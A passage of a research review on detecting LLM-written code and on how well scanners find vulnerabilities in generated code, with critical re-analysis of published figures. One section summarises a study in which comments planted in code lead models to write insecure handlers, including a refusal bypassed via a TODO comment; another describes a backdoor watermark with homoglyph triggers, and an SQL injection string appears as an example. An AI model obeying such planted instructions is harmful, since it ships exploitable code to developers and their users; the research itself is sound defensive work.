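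Some code watermarks are instead meant to prove who owns a model. In *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a model a harmless backdoor, so that its owner can recognise a stolen copy by entering a secret trigger. The trigger is made of letters from other alphabets that look like ordinary ones, such as a Cyrillic "а", spread across several names. ONION detected at most 7.8% of these triggers. Because checking for this watermark means entering the trigger into the model, it doesn't help a teacher who has only a student's program.

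Even a watermark on the code itself works only if the company that runs the generator adds it, and someone with an open model can leave it out. *CodeVision* cites evidence that edits that don't change what a program does can easily defeat watermark detection. Renaming a variable, for example, changes some of the marked tokens directly. It can also change which of the following tokens count as green, because the list of green tokens depends on the preceding tokens.

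## How far can detectors of LLM-written code be trusted?

Most of the scores in the previous section come from researchers who tested their own detectors, usually on code similar to what they had used to develop them. The same detectors do far worse when other people test them on different code, and some label nearly every program the same way.

### Detectors with only one answer

In *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (2026), Djire compared three existing detectors with eight general-purpose language models, which were asked only whether a person or a model wrote a program. The test used 18 programming problems in C++, Java and Python. Each problem had one human solution and one from each of seven generators, including ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and StarCoder. The test compared every generator's programs with the same 18 human solutions.

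Two of the detectors, GPTSniffer and one listed as DetectCodeGPT, had an accuracy of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.00 for all seven generators, because they labelled almost everything machine-written. That label is right for the 18 machine-written programs and wrong for the 18 human ones, so the accuracy is 18/36. The F1 is zero because Djire made human code the positive class, and the detectors identified practically none of it. With machine-written code as the positive class, the same labels would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

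GPT-3.5 made the opposite mistake and labeled nearly everything human-written. It therefore has an F1 of about 0.67 in Djire's table, while GPTZero has an F1 below 0.3 despite slightly higher accuracy. Ranking the two by F1 would put GPT-3.5 first even though it gave almost the same answer every time.

Macro-F1 treats the two mistakes alike because it averages over both classes. If a detector gives every program the same label, and a share p of the programs really has that label, then

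$$\text{accuracy} = p, \qquad \text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2p}{1+p} = \frac{p}{1+p}$$

On a balanced test, this gives a macro-F1 of 0.33. Readers can also use the formula to spot a one-answer detector from its published scores. Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code*, ran GPTSniffer on 24 sets of human and machine-written programs. On one set, its accuracy was 32.26% and its macro-F1 was 24.39%, which is what the formula gives for p = 0.3226. In 17 of the 24 sets, it recognised no human programs.

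GPT-5-mini was the best judge in Djire's test, with an F1 between 0.75 and 0.95, depending on the generator. A newer model isn't necessarily a better judge. Gemini 3 Flash classified only 8% of the programs correctly when the generator was CodeWhisperer, Amazon's coding assistant. The scores imply that it labelled nearly all the human solutions as machine-written and most of CodeWhisperer's as human-written.

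GPT-5-mini's F1 also depended on the wording of the question, falling to between 0.25 and 0.40 when the prompt told it to consider the program's vocabulary and purpose first. These figures are doubtful, because the accuracy of 0.83 and F1 of 0.40 that Djire reports for ChatGPT's programs are inconsistent. An accuracy of 0.83 on 36 programs means about six errors, and even if all six were on human programs, the F1 would still be 0.80. Perhaps the model gave no usable verdict on many of the human programs, but Djire doesn't explain the mismatch.

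Eighteen human programs are also too few for a precise estimate. If a judge recognised 15 of them, its recall would be 83%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 59% to 96%. The sample is large enough to show that the two detectors failed, but too small to rank the better judges reliably.

### Do detectors have a half-life?

Djire argues that detectors become obsolete as code generators change, and calls the limited time a detector stays useful its half-life. The claim may well be true, but the experiment doesn't show it.

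The seven generators date from around 2023, and one of them is ChatGPT, the model whose code GPTSniffer was trained to recognise. The two detectors' errors also don't fit the explanation that newer models write more like people. If that were the cause, the detectors should have missed machine-written code, but they caught almost all of it and misclassified human code.

In 2024, Suh and colleagues tested GPTSniffer, a detector trained on Java written by humans and by ChatGPT, on Java programs from two other collections. In the comparisons with ChatGPT code, it labelled every human-written program as machine-written. The language and the generator were the same as in its training data, so the change of collection probably caused the errors.

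The DetectCodeGPT result is also hard to interpret because Djire's account doesn't make clear which method was run or what threshold it used. DetectCodeGPT is the name of Shi and colleagues' method, but Djire's table entry cites a 2024 paper by Xu and Sheng on detecting machine-written assignments by their perplexity. A badly chosen threshold can make any scoring method label all code machine-written, even if its scores separate human-written from machine-written code well. The result is therefore weak evidence against Shi and colleagues' detector.

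*CoDet-M4* tests detectors on the same 126 machine-written programs. Its best detector, a version of UniXcoder trained on code from five generators, caught 87.3% of them, and a version of CodeBERT caught 50%. Some detectors can thus recognise code from generators they weren't trained on. But the test included no human-written programs, so a detector that labelled everything machine-written would have scored 100%.

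A model's age doesn't reliably predict how hard its code is to detect, either. In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to identify the family of models that wrote a program. The best detector misclassified 47.6% of the code from the StarCoder family as human, compared with 0.6% of the code from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, although the first StarCoder is older than both. They suggest that StarCoder's code resembles human code because it was trained mostly on open-source programs.

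To measure how a detector ages, a researcher would have to keep the tasks and the human code fixed, set the detector's false-positive rate once, and compare its recall on code generated by models from successive years.

### Unfamiliar code

A change in the kind of code usually hurts a detector's performance more than a change of programming language. For *Droid*, Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) collected over a million programs in seven languages, with machine-written code from 43 models. They trained the same detector separately on each of three kinds of code and tested each version on all three. The table gives F1 scores as percentages, averaged over human and machine-written code and weighted by class size.

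| Trained on | General software | Programming problems | Research and data science |
|---|---|---|---|
| General software | 99.30 | 53.73 | 76.46 |
| Programming problems | 49.63 | 98.26 | 60.78 |
| Research and data science | 47.01 | 48.02 | 72.55 |

A detector that is almost perfect on competition exercises is close to useless on ordinary software. When Orel and colleagues instead trained on a single programming language, scores averaged between 87 and 90 across all the languages. Transfer was weakest between C or C++ and Go, at 67.32, and from JavaScript to Python, at 68.98.

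The UniXcoder detector in *CoDet-M4* also did worse on unfamiliar code. Its F1 was 98.65 on familiar code, 88.96 on new languages and 55.01 on new kinds of code (very short programs and fragments of larger ones). On the short programs alone, its accuracy was 74.87%, but its average recall over the two classes was 49.90%, about what it would get by giving every program the same label.

Retraining can restore much of the lost performance. On the Droid data, Orel and colleagues measured an average F1 of 41.07 for GPTSniffer as published and 91.56 after training it on their own examples. The low score therefore came from the old training data rather than the detector's design. The improvement holds for code like the new examples but may not carry over to unfamiliar code.

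Suh and colleagues found that such gains can disappear when a classifier is tested on a different collection of code. They trained a range of classifiers on code from four generators and tested them on the same collection and on others. Their best classifier, which used a program's grammatical structure, had a macro-F1 of 82.55 on its own collection and 43.21 on the others. The classifier that transferred best used eight simple measurements, such as the number of blank lines and the depth of nesting, and reached only 51.03.

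AICD Bench is a harder test, with two million programs from 77 models. For its main task, detectors learn from programming problems in three languages, then face new languages and new kinds of software. Averaged over all the detectors, Orel and colleagues report these macro-F1 scores:

| | Familiar language | New language |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Research code and general software | 0.20 | 0.21 |

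Random guessing on the whole test would score 0.46, more than any of the trained detectors. A detector can do worse than guessing if it has learned a pattern that doesn't hold in the new data. Six of the simpler classifiers all score 0.1802, which, by the formula above, is the score for always giving a label that fits 22% of the programs. The reported score for always choosing the more common label, 0.4383, corresponds to the other 78%, so these six classifiers always chose the rarer label.

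That label was presumably "machine-written", because Orel and colleagues found human programs that every detector misclassified but no such machine-written programs. They take this as a sign that detectors identify machine-written code effectively, but it isn't good evidence, because a single detector that always answers "machine-written" guarantees the result.

A general-purpose model did better here, as in Djire's test. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.62 on a 5% sample of the programs when it reasoned step by step. It may have done better because it hadn't trained on the misleading examples. The newest generators in the benchmark date from 2025, so these results are weak evidence of how well detectors work on code from this year's models.

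Task 13 of SemEval-2026 shows how much careful training can help. Chauhan and Nur found that 33.4% of its test samples mix code with ordinary text, which none of the training samples do. A standard CodeBERT classifier had an F1 of 0.305 on the test. Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026), in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, reached 0.789 by training a larger language model to answer with a single label. They balanced the examples across languages and trained on the data only once, in small steps, so that the model would learn fewer quirks of the training code.

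Chauhan and Nur's system did even better, but they designed parts of it around what they knew about the test, including its mixture of code and text. Teachers and companies rarely know in advance how the code they check will differ from a detector's training data.

### Disguised and mixed code

A student who wants to hide a model's work can ask the model to write like a person, and someone with more expertise can train a model to prefer human-looking code. Orel and colleagues used both methods to make disguised samples for the Droid tests. The false-alarm rates in this table are calculated from the recall they report for human code.

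| Detector | Human code wrongly flagged | Disguised machine-written code caught |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 16% | 48% |
| GPTSniffer, as published | 35% | 49% |
| CoDet-M4's detector, as published | 62% | 63% |
| GPTZero | 47% | 10% |
| GPTSniffer, retrained | 3% | 55% |
| DroidDetect, larger version | 2% | 92% |

CoDet-M4's detector caught most of the disguised LLM code, but it flagged human code just as often, so its verdicts were almost useless for telling the two apart. GPTZero was more likely to flag human code than disguised code. DroidDetect, Orel and colleagues' own detector, did well because its training included disguised samples from the same sources, so a new disguise could work better against it.

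The evidence on how renaming affects detectors seems contradictory at first. Replacing half of the names in a program defeated Ye and colleagues' rewriting detector, as the previous section explained. But when Suh and colleagues replaced all the variable names with `var_1`, `var_2` and so on, the F1 of their best detector fell by only 0.38 points. Removing comments lowered it by 3.82 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

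Suh and colleagues, by contrast, retrained their detector on the altered code. Their experiment shows that authorship leaves traces besides names and comments, but not that a detector trained on normal code would still work after a student changed the names.

They didn't test changes to blank lines, because their best detector reads a program's syntax tree, which leaves blank lines out. Such a detector should be hard to fool by changing the layout. DetectCodeGPT is more vulnerable to layout changes because it relies on spacing. Neither result shows how often a detector would fail after an automatic formatter has tidied both human-written and machine-written code.

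Much real code has more than one author, so it can be unclear how a detector should label it. A programmer may write the first half of a function and let a model finish it, or ask a model to tidy up the whole thing. *CoDet-M4* reports an F1 of 39.36 for the UniXcoder detector on such code and concludes that the detector completely fails. That F1 makes the detector look worse than it is. Every program in the test was mixed and counted as machine-written, and the score is consistent with an average over two classes, one of them empty, in which case a perfect detector would have scored 50. The accuracy of 64.71% is easier to interpret, and means that the detector flagged about two thirds of the mixed programs.

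Retraining the detector with a third label for mixed code helped. Its F1 over the three classes was 86.10, though again on code similar to its training examples. In AICD Bench, where many of the mixed programs came from a new source, Orel and colleagues' best detector correctly identified only 39.1% of mixed programs and labelled 58.1% as entirely machine-written. It also mislabelled 23.3% of human programs, most often as "mixed". In SemEval's four-way task, Skurla and colleagues reached a macro-F1 of 0.686, and mixed code was again their weakest class.

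Mistaking mixed code for machine-written code matters a great deal if a course lets students ask a model to correct their work but not to write it, though it doesn't matter if the course forbids any use of a model.

### Does authorship reveal which code is harmful?

A security team that reviews generated code more closely assumes that models write riskier code. Ji and colleagues looked for a link between generated code and real bugs. They ran DetectCodeGPT on bugs that people had confirmed, dated after October 2021, from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which catalogues known security flaws, and OSS-Fuzz, a service that finds bugs in open-source software by feeding programs unexpected inputs. It flagged 10.79% of the NVD bugs and 5.56% of the OSS-Fuzz bugs as likely to involve machine-written code.

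Ji and colleagues call these shares small and suggest that developers may have corrected the models' code before adding it to their projects. But a share of bugs can't show whether code is unusually buggy unless one also knows its share of all code. If b is the flagged share of buggy files and s is the flagged share of all files in the same projects, the rate of bugs in flagged files, relative to the rate in other files, is

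$$\frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-s}{s}$$

For the NVD figure of 10.79%, the result could point either way:

| Share of all files flagged | Bug rate in flagged files, relative to other files |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 times |
| 10.79% | The same |
| 30% | 0.28 times |

Ji and colleagues don't report what share of the code the detector flagged in the projects that the bugs came from. They do report it for the eight other projects in their study, where it varied widely. In 2025, it was 22.19% in Act and 69.62% in Go-github. Comparing the bugs with either project would make flagged code look unusually safe, but the bugs came from different projects and probably from different kinds of code.

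The detector's errors are a more serious problem. In October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, the detector flagged 82.16% of Go-github. GitHub Copilot already existed in an early form, but it can't plausibly have written most of that project. Ji and colleagues warn that these early figures don't measure the use of language models. They found that much of the flagged code was repetitive test code, which stays predictable, whoever wrote it, when the detector changes the code's spacing.

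Suppose the detector catches a share r of machine-written files and wrongly flags a share f of human ones. If a share θ of the buggy files is machine-written, it will flag

$$b = r\theta + f(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{b-f}{r-f}$$

In 2021, the detector flagged 10.64% of the code in Act. If humans wrote nearly all of that code and the false-positive rate is similar for the buggy files, almost all of the 10.79% flagged in NVD would be false alarms. With a recall of 60%, θ, the estimated share of LLM-written code, would be about 0.3% for NVD. For OSS-Fuzz it would be negative, which means that the assumed false-positive rate is too high for those files. The true false-positive rate on the buggy files is unknown.

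The share of code flagged also depends heavily on the threshold. When Ji and colleagues lowered it by 20%, the detector flagged over 90% of the code in all eight projects.

The comparison is also hard to interpret because Ji and colleagues ran the detector on the whole file containing each bug, which doesn't establish whether a person or a model wrote the bug itself. The detector is also especially likely to flag test code, while reported vulnerabilities presumably occur mostly in the code that users run, so the flagged share of NVD bugs would be low even if authorship had nothing to do with security.

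Knowing the overall flagged share would solve only part of the problem, because detector errors also tend to make real differences look smaller. Suppose models wrote 20% of all files but 40% of the buggy ones, making their files about 2.7 times as likely as other files to have a bug. A detector with a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 30% would flag 36% of all files and 42% of the buggy ones, so flagged files would appear only about 1.3 times as likely as unflagged ones to have a bug.

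Even a real difference in risk may be of little use for choosing what to review. In another invented example, a company has 1,000 files, half of them written by models, and 6% of the machine-written files and 4% of the human-written ones contain a flaw. Reviewers with a perfect authorship detector would have to read all 500 machine-written files to find 30 of the 50 flawed files, and they would miss the other 20.

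The imperfect detector from the previous example would flag 450 files. About 24 of them would be flawed if the detector's errors were unrelated to the flaws. A random sample of 450 files would include between 22 and 23 flawed files on average.

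## How well do scanners find vulnerabilities in generated code?

A team can look for flaws in code without knowing who wrote it. Programmers had scanners for this long before language models, and the same scanners now check generated code. In tests, they have caught between 4% and 94% of insecure programs, depending mostly on which flaws the test included.

### One web handler, checked four ways

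A web handler is a function that a server runs when a visitor opens a particular page. This one, in Python, takes a name from the visitor's request and looks up that person's email address:

```python
@app.route('/email')
def email():
    name = request.args.get('name')
    query = "SELECT email FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return str(db.execute(query).fetchall())
```

It works for the name Ada. But if a visitor enters `' OR '1'='1`, the database receives the condition `name = '' OR '1'='1'`, which is true for every user, and the page lists everybody's address. This flaw is SQL injection, number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw. The usual fix is a parameterised query, `db.execute("SELECT email FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))`, which sends the name separately from the command, so the name can't change the command.

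**Pattern rules** search for code that resembles a known flaw. The simplest rules match raw text. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) includes one for calls to `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking that it fits. Bandit, a scanner for Python, converts the program into a syntax tree and checks the tree. Semgrep covers many languages, and its rules look much like the code they match. A rule that searches for `execute(... + ...)` would miss the handler above, because the handler joins the strings one line earlier. A broader rule that flags any SQL text joined to a variable would catch it, but would also flag a harmless program where the variable holds a fixed table name.

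**Taint analysis** is static analysis that follows untrusted input from sources, where it enters the program, to sinks, where it could do harm. It needs lists of sources, sinks and sanitisers, which make the input safe. In the handler, `request.args.get` is a source, so `name` is tainted. `query` contains `name`, so it is tainted too, and it reaches `db.execute`, a sink. CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, can trace such paths across several functions. It converts source code into a database that includes data-flow graphs, and each query searches this database for a particular weakness (*Security of LLM-generated Code*, 2026). *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) notes that fixed lists of sources and sinks lead to both missed vulnerabilities and false alarms.

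An LLM judge reads the handler and assesses whether it is vulnerable. It may detect a missing permission check that lets any visitor look up any user, a flaw that general pattern rules can't describe, but its assessment may also be wrong.

The last option is to **run the code**. A tester starts the server with a small database, sends the attack string and counts the addresses that come back. A successful attack is strong evidence of a flaw, but if it fails, other inputs might still work.

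The table shows what the three mechanical checks would do with four versions of the handler.

| Version | Broad pattern rule | Taint analysis | Test with `' OR '1'='1` |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed above | Alert | Alert | Attack succeeds |
| The programmer fixes the name in advance | False alarm | No alert | Visitor has nothing to change |
| Deletes the word "OR" from the name first | Alert | Alert, unless it treats the deletion as a sanitiser | Attack fails, but others would succeed |
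| Parameterised query, no permission check | No alert | No alert | Attack fails, but anyone can still read any address |

Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, found that GPT-4o often wrote a faulty safety check of this kind. The code should redirect visitors only to example.com, but it may also accept an address that starts with that name, followed by an @ sign and another site. CodeQL and Semgrep raised no alert, and GPT-4o presented the code as secure until the researchers mentioned the risk of open redirects.

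### Insecure instructions in comments

*Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) studies how often models write insecure code when a comment in the file tells them to. An attacker could plant such a comment in a forum answer or a shared library and wait for a developer to copy it. The attack doesn't need a backdoor, since an ordinary model may treat the comment as an instruction.

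The study tested ten open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each model completed 700 small web handlers whose comments asked for something insecure, such as running any operating-system command the visitor names. The handlers covered ten types of flaw, including SQL injection. Each model also completed 700 ordinary Python tasks with harmless instructions.

Five detectors scored every output: Bandit, a taint analyser, a set of handwritten pattern rules, a search for passwords and keys left in the code, and Phi-3, a small language model used as a judge. An output counted as vulnerable if any detector reported a weakness of medium severity or higher.

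By this measure, 77.4% to 92.3% of the outputs were vulnerable, depending on the model, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on the ordinary tasks. Among the vulnerable outputs, 86.2% to 91.0% had a weakness rated high or critical. Larger models were no safer. On average, 84.5% of outputs were vulnerable for models trained to follow instructions and 86.5% for base models, which lack that training. In a small extra test on two models, moving the comment to the top or bottom of the file made no significant difference.

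In every web handler, a visitor's input reaches a sensitive operation, whereas most of the ordinary tasks give a model little opportunity to write a vulnerability. Some of the difference between 5% and 80% or 90% therefore comes from the type of task. Munir and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a fair comparison would use the same handlers and change only the instruction.

The prompt also included an instruction to complete every part marked with a TODO comment. Following the insecure comment was therefore the whole task, with no competing request from the developer. The results show that these models readily carry out a plain request for insecure code, but not how often a planted comment would override a developer's request in a real coding assistant.

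The ten models are also small. The only evidence on a larger model is one example, in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a direct request to let visitors set administrator attributes but wrote the code when the request appeared as a TODO comment.

### What each screen caught

Munir and colleagues then treated three of the detectors as filters that could block an output. The table shows the share of vulnerable outputs each flagged.

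| Screen | Vulnerable according to all five detectors | Vulnerable according to the other detectors only |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 21.4% | 20.7% |
| Taint analysis | 32.1% | 31.4% |
| LLM judge | 71.0% | 67.9% |
| All three together | 78.4% | 74.5% |

The first column is circular because Bandit's own alerts help decide which outputs count as vulnerable, so every alert counts as correct, even a false one. The second column uses a leave-one-out reference, which excludes the screen under test, and its figures are only slightly lower.

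The two columns also reveal how much each screen found that no other detector did. If a screen flags a share c of the outputs in the first column and l in the second, the share that it alone flagged is

$$e = \frac{c-l}{1-l}$$

This gives about 1% each for Bandit and taint analysis and about 10% for the LLM judge. Adding Bandit would therefore change very little for someone who already runs the other detectors.

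Leaving one detector out doesn't solve the bigger problem that no person checked whether the flagged outputs were really vulnerable. Munir and colleagues checked whether the outputs did the requested task, but the vulnerability labels come entirely from software, so a flaw that all five detectors missed appears in neither column.

Some outputs may also have been wrongly labelled vulnerable. The three screens together missed 21.6% of the outputs with that label. Only the other two detectors, the handwritten pattern rules and the search for passwords, can have flagged those outputs. If many of them were false alarms by the pattern rules, the screens did better than the table suggests. Without the pattern rules, the share of outputs labelled vulnerable falls to about 62% to 79% for eight of the models and 46% to 54% for the other two. This is still far above the rate on ordinary tasks, but the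 drop shows how much the label depends on which detectors are used.

Munir and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate for any individual screen. The 1.7% to 5.1% on ordinary tasks is an upper limit on the combined false-positive rate of all five detectors, since some of those findings may be real. But those tasks give a scanner little to flag, and a web developer would need to know how often the screens flag secure web handlers. An LLM judge that flagged 70% of all handlers, secure or not, would do about as well in the table as Phi-3 did.

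### Comparing scanners with independent verdicts

In Firouzi and Ghafari's study, a human reviewer examined 1,080 Python samples that GPT-4o had written, and a second checked 108 of them. The two reviewers had very high agreement, and they judged 39% of the samples vulnerable.

Semgrep classified 60% of the samples as secure and the reviewers classified 61% as secure, but they often disagreed about which ones. Semgrep's recall was 54% and its precision 52%, so it missed about 195 vulnerable samples and flagged about 210 secure ones. Because these errors nearly cancelled out, comparing only the overall shares of secure code would make Semgrep look almost perfect.

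CodeQL flagged code less readily, with a recall of 34% and a precision of 67%. Counting only the samples that both tools flagged raised precision to 76% but lowered recall to 30%.

The paper also reports that Semgrep agreed with the reviewers on 65% of samples and CodeQL on 61%. But the recall and precision it reports imply about 63% for Semgrep and 68% for CodeQL, so it is unclear which tool agreed with the reviewers more often. The reviewers checked each sample only for the type of flaw its task was designed to provoke, so some alerts that look false may concern real flaws of another type.

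Lunghi and colleagues compared Bandit and Semgrep with three other standards. They considered only working programs and counted a program as flagged if either scanner raised an alert. The table gives their results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the most capable of their three models, with false-positive rates calculated from the other figures.

| Test | How they judged security | Insecure programs | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
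|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | Security tests | 62.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% | 2% |
| BaxBench | Attacks on the running server | 41.0% | 32.4% | 38.6% | 36% |
| RiskyPy | LLM judge | 45.5% | 93.8% | 47.6% | 86% |

The 93.8% recall on RiskyPy is largely due to how the test's designers chose its tasks. They kept a task only if Bandit or Semgrep flagged a model's solution to it. The scanners then flagged nearly all the new solutions too, including most of those judged secure. SecEvalPlus contains many flaws without a recognisable pattern, and the scanners flagged almost nothing in it.

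On BaxBench, the scanners flagged secure programs slightly more often than insecure ones. The most common alert warned that a server was accepting connections from any address, which the task required it to do. A rule that matches code without taking its purpose into account will flag such a setting even when it is intentional.

The RiskyPy results also depend on a difficult judgement. Two experts who each labelled the same 50 programs agreed on only 33. The LLM judge agreed with each expert slightly more often than they agreed with each other, so its verdicts are reasonable by that standard, but they are not a firm ground truth.

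Scanners can do just as badly on code that people write. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026), Semgrep flagged 46.5% of vulnerable C and C++ cases and 47.9% of cases where programmers had already fixed the flaw. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested the free edition of Semgrep on four web plugins with known vulnerabilities. Semgrep found none of them but reported 19 other issues. An LLM-based method found three of the four, though not in every run.

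### Running attacks on code that passed

A clean report from a scanner is therefore weak evidence of safety. Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, measured how often they could attack code that had one. They scanned 1,355 Python files with Bandit and Semgrep, and 654 produced no alert. The clean files then went through two more stages:

1. An AI agent based on GPT-5.4 nano read each file and listed possible weaknesses. The researchers ran it five times and kept a weakness if it appeared at least three times. This left 394 candidates in 235 files.
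2. A second agent, using the same model, wrote attack programs for each candidate and ran them in an isolated container without network access. A weakness counted as confirmed if at least three of five attempts succeeded.

The second agent confirmed 120 weaknesses in 83 files, or 12.69% of the files that had passed both scanners. Including partial successes raises the share to 14.53%.

These percentages are weak evidence about ordinary generated code, because 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses came from RedCode, a collection of deliberately risky programs. In SecurityEval, which contains more realistic programming tasks, the agent confirmed only 2 of 37 candidates.

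The true share of vulnerable files could be higher, because nobody attacked the 419 files in which the first agent found nothing. It could also be lower, because both agents use the same model and may make the same mistakes. For example, the second agent confirmed all 29 candidates that involved predictable random numbers. Pourleyli and colleagues note that confirming these often means only showing that the random-number generator isn't designed for security. Using such a generator is a serious flaw in a password-reset link but doesn't matter in a dice game.

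Neither scanner reported weak password hashing anywhere in the collection, but the second agent confirmed nine cases. The most common confirmed weakness was code that an attacker can force to use too much memory or time, which is hard to detect without running the code.

Running attacks takes far more computation than scanning. The scanners processed all 1,355 files in 77 seconds, while the agents took 28.7 hours and 96.3 million tokens. Five attempts at one candidate used about 180,000 tokens on average. Attack testing therefore suits a few important files better than every suggestion a coding assistant makes.

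### Secure code that doesn't work

Code can also pass a security check because it does nothing useful. An empty file has no vulnerabilities. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, examined whether this distorts the reported success of three methods for making models write safer code:

- SVEN adds a learned prefix to the model's input that steers it towards secure code.
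- SafeCoder trains the model further on examples of secure code.
- PromSec repeatedly repairs the code and rewrites the prompt until a scanner has nothing left to report or the method reaches its limit.

They ran all three on the same Python tasks, with tests that check whether each program works and whether it is secure. The table gives shares of all the programs each method should have produced, including the cases where SVEN and SafeCoder sometimes produced nothing.

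| Method | No CodeQL alert | No Bandit alert | Secure according to GPT-4o | Passed the tests | Did not run correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 61.2% | 7.0% | 5.8% | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 54.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 80.7% | 20.6% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

For SVEN, the share of code that CodeQL rated secure is 11.4 times the share that passed the tests. The ratio is 21.6 for SafeCoder and 7.4 for PromSec. The paper bases its claim that static analysers overstate security by 7 to 21 times on these ratios.

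The ratios combine two problems, since CodeQL both misses flaws and clears broken programs, which it was not designed to detect. Of the programs that ran, 17% of SVEN's, 8% of SafeCoder's and 33% of PromSec's passed the tests. If CodeQL cleared the programs that ran as often as those that didn't, it overstated the security of the ones that ran by factors of about 5, 11 and 3. Broken programs would then explain roughly half of the overstatement.

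The paper also states that 37% to 60% of the "secure" outputs didn't work, but those are percentages of all expected outputs. The share among outputs CodeQL cleared must be higher for two of the methods. For SVEN, 46.0% of the expected programs failed to run and CodeQL flagged only 13.1%, so at least 32.9% were both broken and cleared, which is about half of everything CodeQL cleared. The same calculation gives at least 44% for SafeCoder and 59% for PromSec.

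Tessa and colleagues also report results for a stricter standard, which should require a program to satisfy both scanners, GPT-4o and the tests. By this standard, the rates are 7.0% for SVEN, 10.2% for SafeCoder and 15.5% for PromSec. All three are higher than the share of programs that passed the tests, which is impossible if the standard included the tests. The test results in the table are therefore safer to use.

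Broken code can look secure. One PromSec program was supposed to read data from a web request, but it crashed because it called a function that the request didn't have. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all classified the program as secure. In another case, PromSec wrote sound code for creating an encryption key but left out the function that the task asked for, so other programs couldn't call the code.

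The gap between the CodeQL and test results widened when Tessa and colleagues reversed the security advice in the prompt's comments, for example from "validate inputs" to "disable input validation". For PromSec, the share of programs without a CodeQL alert rose to 99.4%, while the share that passed the tests fell from 13.3% to 3.1%. Judged by CodeQL alone, the code would have seemed slightly safer after the attack.

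The three methods use models from 2022 and 2023, so this audit is better evidence about how to measure security than about the code current models write.

### Why one score has to cover both

Measuring security and function separately doesn't reveal how many programs have both. If a share s of programs is secure and a share w works, the share that is secure and works can lie anywhere in the range

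$$\max(0,\ s+w-1)\ \le\ \text{secure and working}\ \le\ \min(s,w)$$

When 60% of programs are secure and 40% work, the share that are both secure and working could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. Narrowing that range requires testing the same programs for both properties.

Even testing code with real attacks can give misleading results if researchers don't also check whether the code works. Lunghi and colleagues tested Steering, a method that runs Semgrep after each line a model writes. When Semgrep raises an alert, Steering deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert to the prompt and lets the model continue. On BaxBench, this reduced the share of DeepSeek's applications that an attack could exploit from 32.1% to 22.2%. But the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that both worked and resisted attack fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

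The main cause was again the alert about accepting connections from any address. Across the experiments, the models followed it in 79 of 83 cases, despite an instruction in the prompt to put the task first. The resulting servers couldn't receive outside connections, so neither users nor the attacks could reach them.

Steering was more useful on RiskyPy, where the alerts rarely contradicted the task. DeepSeek's share of programs that worked and were secure rose from 52.5% to 64.4% according to the LLM judge, and from 10.0% to 57.1% according to the scanners. A model that receives a scanner's alerts learns to avoid triggering them, which makes that scanner a poor measure of the result. Over 12 such comparisons on RiskyPy, the scanners showed a significant improvement every time, but the LLM judge confirmed only two.

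The scanner may not have been necessary. When DeepSeek criticised and revised its own code without it, 63.5% of the programs worked and were secure, but this took about 18 times as many tokens as normal generation, compared with 1.7 times for Steering. Neither method significantly improved the two Qwen models, which often broke a program when a fix required restructuring it.

### CodeShield

Meta's CodeShield scanner checks code as a language model produces it. It uses Semgrep rules and text patterns, and works with eight programming languages. According to Meta's *CodeShield* documentation, it covers more than 50 CWE categories. It is part of LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of safety filters that Meta also uses in its own products.

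*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes how its system would handle SQL injection. A developer asks a coding agent to let users filter a list by email domain. The agent copies a popular online example that, like the handler at the start of this section, joins the domain directly to the SQL query. The example contains no hidden instructions, so LlamaFirewall's filter for malicious prompts has nothing to detect. CodeShield scans the proposed change and rejects it, and the agent tries again until it uses a parameterised query.

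To keep the delay short, CodeShield scans in two stages. A quick first stage settles about 90% of inputs, typically in under 70 milliseconds. It sends suspicious code to a more thorough second stage, which can bring the total delay to over 300 milliseconds. If inputs took exactly 70 milliseconds when the first stage settled them and 300 when it didn't, the average would be 93. The second stage can overrule a false alarm, but it never receives flaws that the first stage missed, so CodeShield's recall can't exceed that of the first stage.

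Chennabasappa and colleagues report a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%, so about a fifth of insecure code would still get through. Their statement that "unsafe code never lands" is therefore too strong. If half of the test code was insecure, the false-positive rate would be about 3.3%. At that rate, precision would drop to about 56% on a codebase where only 5% of new code is insecure.

These figures don't show that CodeShield is better than Semgrep alone, which had a recall of 54% in Firouzi and Ghafari's test, because the code and labels were different. Even with the same rules, Bandit and Semgrep together ranged from 4.2% to 93.8% across Lunghi and colleagues' tests. A company choosing a scanner would learn more by running each candidate on its own code and having people check both the alerts and a sample of the code that passed.

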